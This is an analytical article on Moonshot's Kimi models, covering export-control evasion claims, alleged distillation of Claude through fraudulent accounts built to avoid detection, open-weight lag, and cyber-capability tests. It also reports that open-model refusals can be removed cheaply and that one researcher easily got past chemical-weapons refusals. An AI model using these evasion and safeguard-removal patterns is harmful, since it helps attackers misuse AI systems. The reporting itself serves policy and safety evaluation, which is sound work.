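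The accusations of rule-breaking concern later models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", and had "likely" trained models on them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The GB300 is one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. The US does not allow Chinese companies to buy Blackwell chips. Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. Later that month, Chen's *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026) reported that the company wanted more Blackwell chips for a much larger model.

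More detailed evidence came in November, when Bloomberg obtained financing documents for a deal to rent Moonshot 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, also Blackwells, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, gives the price as 432 million yuan, or $64.8 million. A Beijing company that describes itself as a DJI drone distributor owned the servers and had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner.

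If the documents are accurate, they support two of the views. Moonshot could get banned chips inside China, but it agreed to pay about four and a half times the American rate. Controls that can be evaded only at that price still act like a very heavy tax. The deal was also small, at 256 chips if each server held the usual eight. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of restricted chips into China, which would matter far more than this deal.

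Renting computing power abroad may matter even more, and its legality is disputed. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Chinese customers computing power in Southeast Asian data centres. US authorities are investigating whether it also diverted chips to China. Kratsios treated Moonshot's access in Thailand as a violation, but Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". The November rule would have been largely unnecessary if those rentals had plainly been illegal all along.

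### Distillation

Chip controls do not restrict distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese labs Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and says they targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. K2 Thinking is strongest at agentic reasoning and tool use.

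Kratsios added in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," he joked (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The timing rules out Fable as the source of most of K3's abilities, but Moonshot could still have used Fable in the last stage of training or made heavier use of older Claude models. Outside experts objected that the White House had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

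Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained little text compared with a full training run. Even if each had contained 10,000 tokens, a generous guess, the total would be 34 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text that trained Kimi K2. But examples of a strong model working through a hard task improve a model much more per token than ordinary web pages do, so the effect was not necessarily small.

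Lambert has argued against treating distillation as the explanation for Chinese progress. His Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes today's distillation as a form of synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. According to a summary of his later essay *The Distillation Panic* (2026), he thinks Anthropic's phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a technique every lab uses with fake identities and other abuses of access. He has since written in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so labs no longer need to distill from Claude or GPT.

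*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues most directly that outputs from frontier models are "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese labs' progress, and that losing them would not slow the labs much. It accepts that these outputs are a very efficient way to get a new model to start reasoning. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* also expects only a temporary setback, but says independent labs such as Moonshot would suffer most because they have less data of their own than the big technology companies. So distillation probably gave Moonshot a useful shortcut, but did not supply the architecture or the large-scale training that K2 Thinking also needed.

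### What would separate the views

The new rental rule will be a better test of export controls than K2 Thinking was. Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. If Chinese labs depend on rented American chips, their next models should come out later or smaller than planned, and they should fall further behind American models during 2027. Moonshot should also have more trouble serving its users.

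If the lag stays at around five months, it will matter which chips trained the new models. A Kimi K4 trained mainly on Huawei chips would be strong evidence for Huang's view. One trained on smuggled Blackwells would show that banned chips are getting past the controls and that China still needs them. Moonshot named its chips in 2025, but it has much less reason to do so now that the White House has accused it of using banned ones.

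Beijing could spoil the test by letting in the H200s from Hong Kong. In that case, comparing Moonshot with labs outside China would help. Mistral, in France, can buy any chip Nvidia sells but has far less money than OpenAI. If labs like Mistral trail the American frontier by as much as Moonshot does, a shortage of money, rather than the controls, could explain most of Moonshot's lag.

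## America's lag in open models and the risks of open release

The United States was trying to catch up with China in open-weight models, even though export controls aim to keep Chinese labs behind American ones. Nathan Lambert made this case in Interconnects in July 2025, four months before K2 Thinking came out. He thought the best open model from an American company was "maybe" Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team had all released obviously more useful models on more permissive terms. He wrote that the gap was growing and called for funding for open research in the United States and Europe.

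OpenAI released open-weight models called gpt-oss that August. CAISI later tested gpt-oss on the same eight benchmarks as K2 Thinking, and the results mostly support Lambert. K2 Thinking scored higher on seven of the eight, including leads of nearly 14 points in software engineering and nearly 13 in graduate-level science. On the two hacking tests, K2 Thinking led on CVE-Bench, by 50.5% to 42.2%, but gpt-oss led on Cybench, by 49.5% to 40.0%.

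OpenAI could have released a better open model than gpt-oss. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters, roughly an eighth as many as K2 Thinking, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 the same week but kept it closed. America therefore lags in open models mostly because of what its companies choose to give away. They earn their money by selling access to their best models. Moonshot sells access too, but it is short of chips. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, says in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) that releasing the weights lets a company like Moonshot "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other firms have built.

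By December 2026 the United States had a much stronger open model, Amazon's Ergo. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far Ergo and earlier open models trailed the closed frontier. For each model, he counted the time from the public release of the first closed model with the same score on an Artificial Analysis index to the release of the open weights.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
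|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 days |

On 3 December, two days after its release, Ergo was 177 days (about six months) behind the closed frontier, and K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. That puts the best American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one. Ergo is much further behind the closed frontier than Llama was in 2024, when Meta still released its best models openly. Raschka's index shows a smaller gap for Moonshot than Epoch AI's, which put K3 about five months behind, so the order of the models is more reliable than the number of days.

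### Who uses these models

K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on most tests but had far fewer downloads. CAISI found that a month after its release, K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. File size explains some of the gap with gpt-oss, since K2 Thinking is about ten times as large as the bigger gpt-oss model. But R1 is also a huge download, so its lead over K2 Thinking is probably due more to its fame.

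Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* why downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from bots and automated software tests, which inflates the numbers, especially for small models. A company that downloads a large model once and serves it to millions of people may add only one download to the count. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked.

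Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion to America's 723 million. Moonshot contributed little to that total, since Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Hosted use shifted even more. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, the Chinese share of open-model use rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. OpenRouter's users probably care more about price than most developers, so the Chinese share among all businesses may be lower.

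American open models can still find users. When Lambert and Brand compared models with others of similar size, the larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 had far fewer than expected. This suggests that the problem is too few good American open models rather than too little demand for them.

Some American companies have built products on Chinese models. The coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to make its Composer 2, according to a news report on Slashdot. The report also names the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among the executives who promote Chinese models as a way to cut costs. Airbnb and DoorDash also use Chinese open models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses at these companies.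 Neither customers nor people who count downloads can easily tell which model a product uses.

K2 Thinking uses a modified version of the MIT licence, a short and very permissive licence common in open-source software. Only commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2", according to Lambert's summary in Interconnects. He found this reasonable but "not 'truly open source'". Moonshot tightened the terms for Kimi K3. According to TechInformed, larger businesses that sell access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot, but companies that use the model only internally do not.

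### Why a release is permanent

OpenAI had planned to release gpt-oss in July 2025, but on the day Kimi K2 came out, it postponed the release for more safety tests. Many people thought Kimi was the reason, though someone at OpenAI told Lambert that this was very likely untrue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Anyone who has a copy can keep it, share it and run it offline. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can fix its own service and publish a new version, but it can't make anyone install that version.

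Safeguards are also weaker. When people use GPT-5 through OpenAI's service, OpenAI can screen their requests, filter the answers and close the accounts of those who misuse it. None of these controls apply to a person running K2 Thinking on their own machines. The only remaining protection is the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which Moonshot trained into parameters that the user can change. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, wrote that users could strip the safeguards from one recent Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

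Shortly after K2 Thinking's release, the researcher David Manheim reported that he could get past its refusals on chemical weapons with little effort, but this was one person's informal test.

A test of refusals shows only how an unmodified model behaves, so a better safety test for an open model assumes that someone will remove the refusals. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the Swiss developers of the open model Apertus do this. Before each release, they also test versions without refusals to check that the model lacks dangerous abilities, and they give early access to outside specialists in cyber defence and in chemical and biological weapons. This standard is demanding, and it gets harder to meet as models become more capable.

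Another concern is that Chinese models will spread the Chinese government's views. CAISI asked K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and measured how often its answers agreed with Communist Party talking points. The model agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese it was about as censored as a May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

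An American company with an English-language customer service bot would therefore see little of this censorship, while a newspaper using the model to summarise Chinese politics in Chinese could see a lot. Owners of the weights can try to train the censorship out, just as they can remove refusals, but they have to know about it first. CAISI's questions would not reveal bias on subjects they didn't cover.

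### What changed with Kimi K3

K2 Thinking probably added little to the risk of hacking, since gpt-oss was about as good at hacking and already free to download. Kimi K3 was a bigger step. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it together in July 2026 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the weights.

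The main test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, ending with data theft, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the second test, ExploitBench, a model must turn known flaws in Google Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Zhipu (Z.ai), had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

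| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full network attacks completed | – | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | – | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was clearly better at hacking than other open models, though clearly worse than the best closed ones. TechInformed points out that step 17 is less than halfway through the work, because the later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge. The testers gave K3 its first foothold in the network, which had no defenders and contained a deliberate route to the end, and they did not penalise it for setting off alarms. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had let it in.

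With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate matters when attempts are easy to repeat. If K3 succeeds one time in ten, 20 independent attempts would give it an 88% chance of at least one success, though on a real network the early failures might alert the defenders.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. The table therefore compares the models' abilities, and understates how useful K3 is to an attacker relative to the public versions of the American models.

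Moonshot took more care with its next model, K3.1 Pro, by removing cyberattack material from its training. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the released model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, while a version trained with the material left in scored 90.5%. K3 had scored 33.3%.

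The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, but K3.1 Pro still kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3 that it would otherwise have had. Moonshot had deliberately kept the model's general coding skills, and a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs will also be fairly good at exploiting them. The filtering was also voluntary, and other labs may not do the same. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

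### The case for openness

People who defend open models usually start with cost and control. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, introduces the company's report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) with a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal. Large AI companies would have little commercial reason to serve either group. Both own their models, so no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the service. The report puts the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60% of the price.

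Open weights also make outside scrutiny easier. Before K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests on it because of how Moonshot was hosting it. With the weights, any laboratory can run the model on its own machines for as long as it likes, study its internal workings and repeat other people's results. But Moonshot and most other developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, which limits scrutiny. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that organisations should be cautious because "we might not know what's in there".

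The most important safety argument is that open models add little risk as long as stronger closed ones exist. An attacker who can already get a closed American model to help has no reason to switch to K3. Open models can also help defenders, and Moonshot gives the example of small organisations with old software that nobody else will check.

Both arguments have some force, but the first assumes that attackers can get the stronger model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April with restricted access. The committee concluded that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Its own example shows a lag of five months, which is hardly different and fits UK AISI's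 July estimate of four to seven months, cited in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). But a model five months behind can now do more. Abilities that Anthropic had limited to selected partners in April were available to anyone by September. The restriction still gave defenders five months to find and fix flaws.

The think tank CNAS (2026) argues for judging the risk by what Chinese systems can do, not only by how far behind they are. There is also some evidence of real harm. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This shows that attackers use open models, but not whether the attack would have failed without them.

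### Should the United States ban Chinese open models?

Kimi K3 turned these worries into a political dispute. In July 2026 the Trump administration was again considering how to limit American use of Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays Axios's reporting. The toughest option was to add labs to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively stop Americans from using their technology without a licence. Officials also discussed public security warnings and limits on government purchases.

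The leading advocates of restrictions in Congress are the Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the two House committees behind the joint report. They compare Chinese models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model may be harder to remove than a radio mast, because companies can rename it, adapt it and build it into other products. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells the main alternative to open weights, objects to them more generally. He wrote that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism".

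Mozilla defends open models wherever they come from, and Chan thinks it would be "a mistake to give up on open weight". *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reports that critics think a ban on Chinese models would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies, and adds that downloadable weights could make it nearly impossible to enforce. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that a ban would expose American weaknesses without slowing China down (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

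The Huawei comparison is weaker than it looks, because a Chinese supplier can stop servicing its equipment but Moonshot can't switch off weights that a company has already downloaded. Open release is dangerous partly because it can't be undone, but this also protects users from being cut off. Dependence is a more realistic worry with future models. Moonshot has already tightened its licence once, and the House committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If later models were restricted, a company that relies on Kimi could be left with an ageing model and no American replacement as good.

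Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that, as of October, Washington had not put any Chinese open-weight lab on the Entity List over distillation and was moving toward narrower measures. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported in September that a bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November, Garbarino and Moolenaar's committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also called for an American open-weight initiative and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

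A ban on Chinese open models would do little to prevent hacking, because criminals and foreign governments could still download the weights. It would mostly affect law-abiding American companies, which would lose their cheapest good option. Restrictions make more sense against hidden bias and dependence in government systems and critical infrastructure, where the government can set conditions on suppliers. But officials would first need the bill of materials to know which products contain Chinese models.
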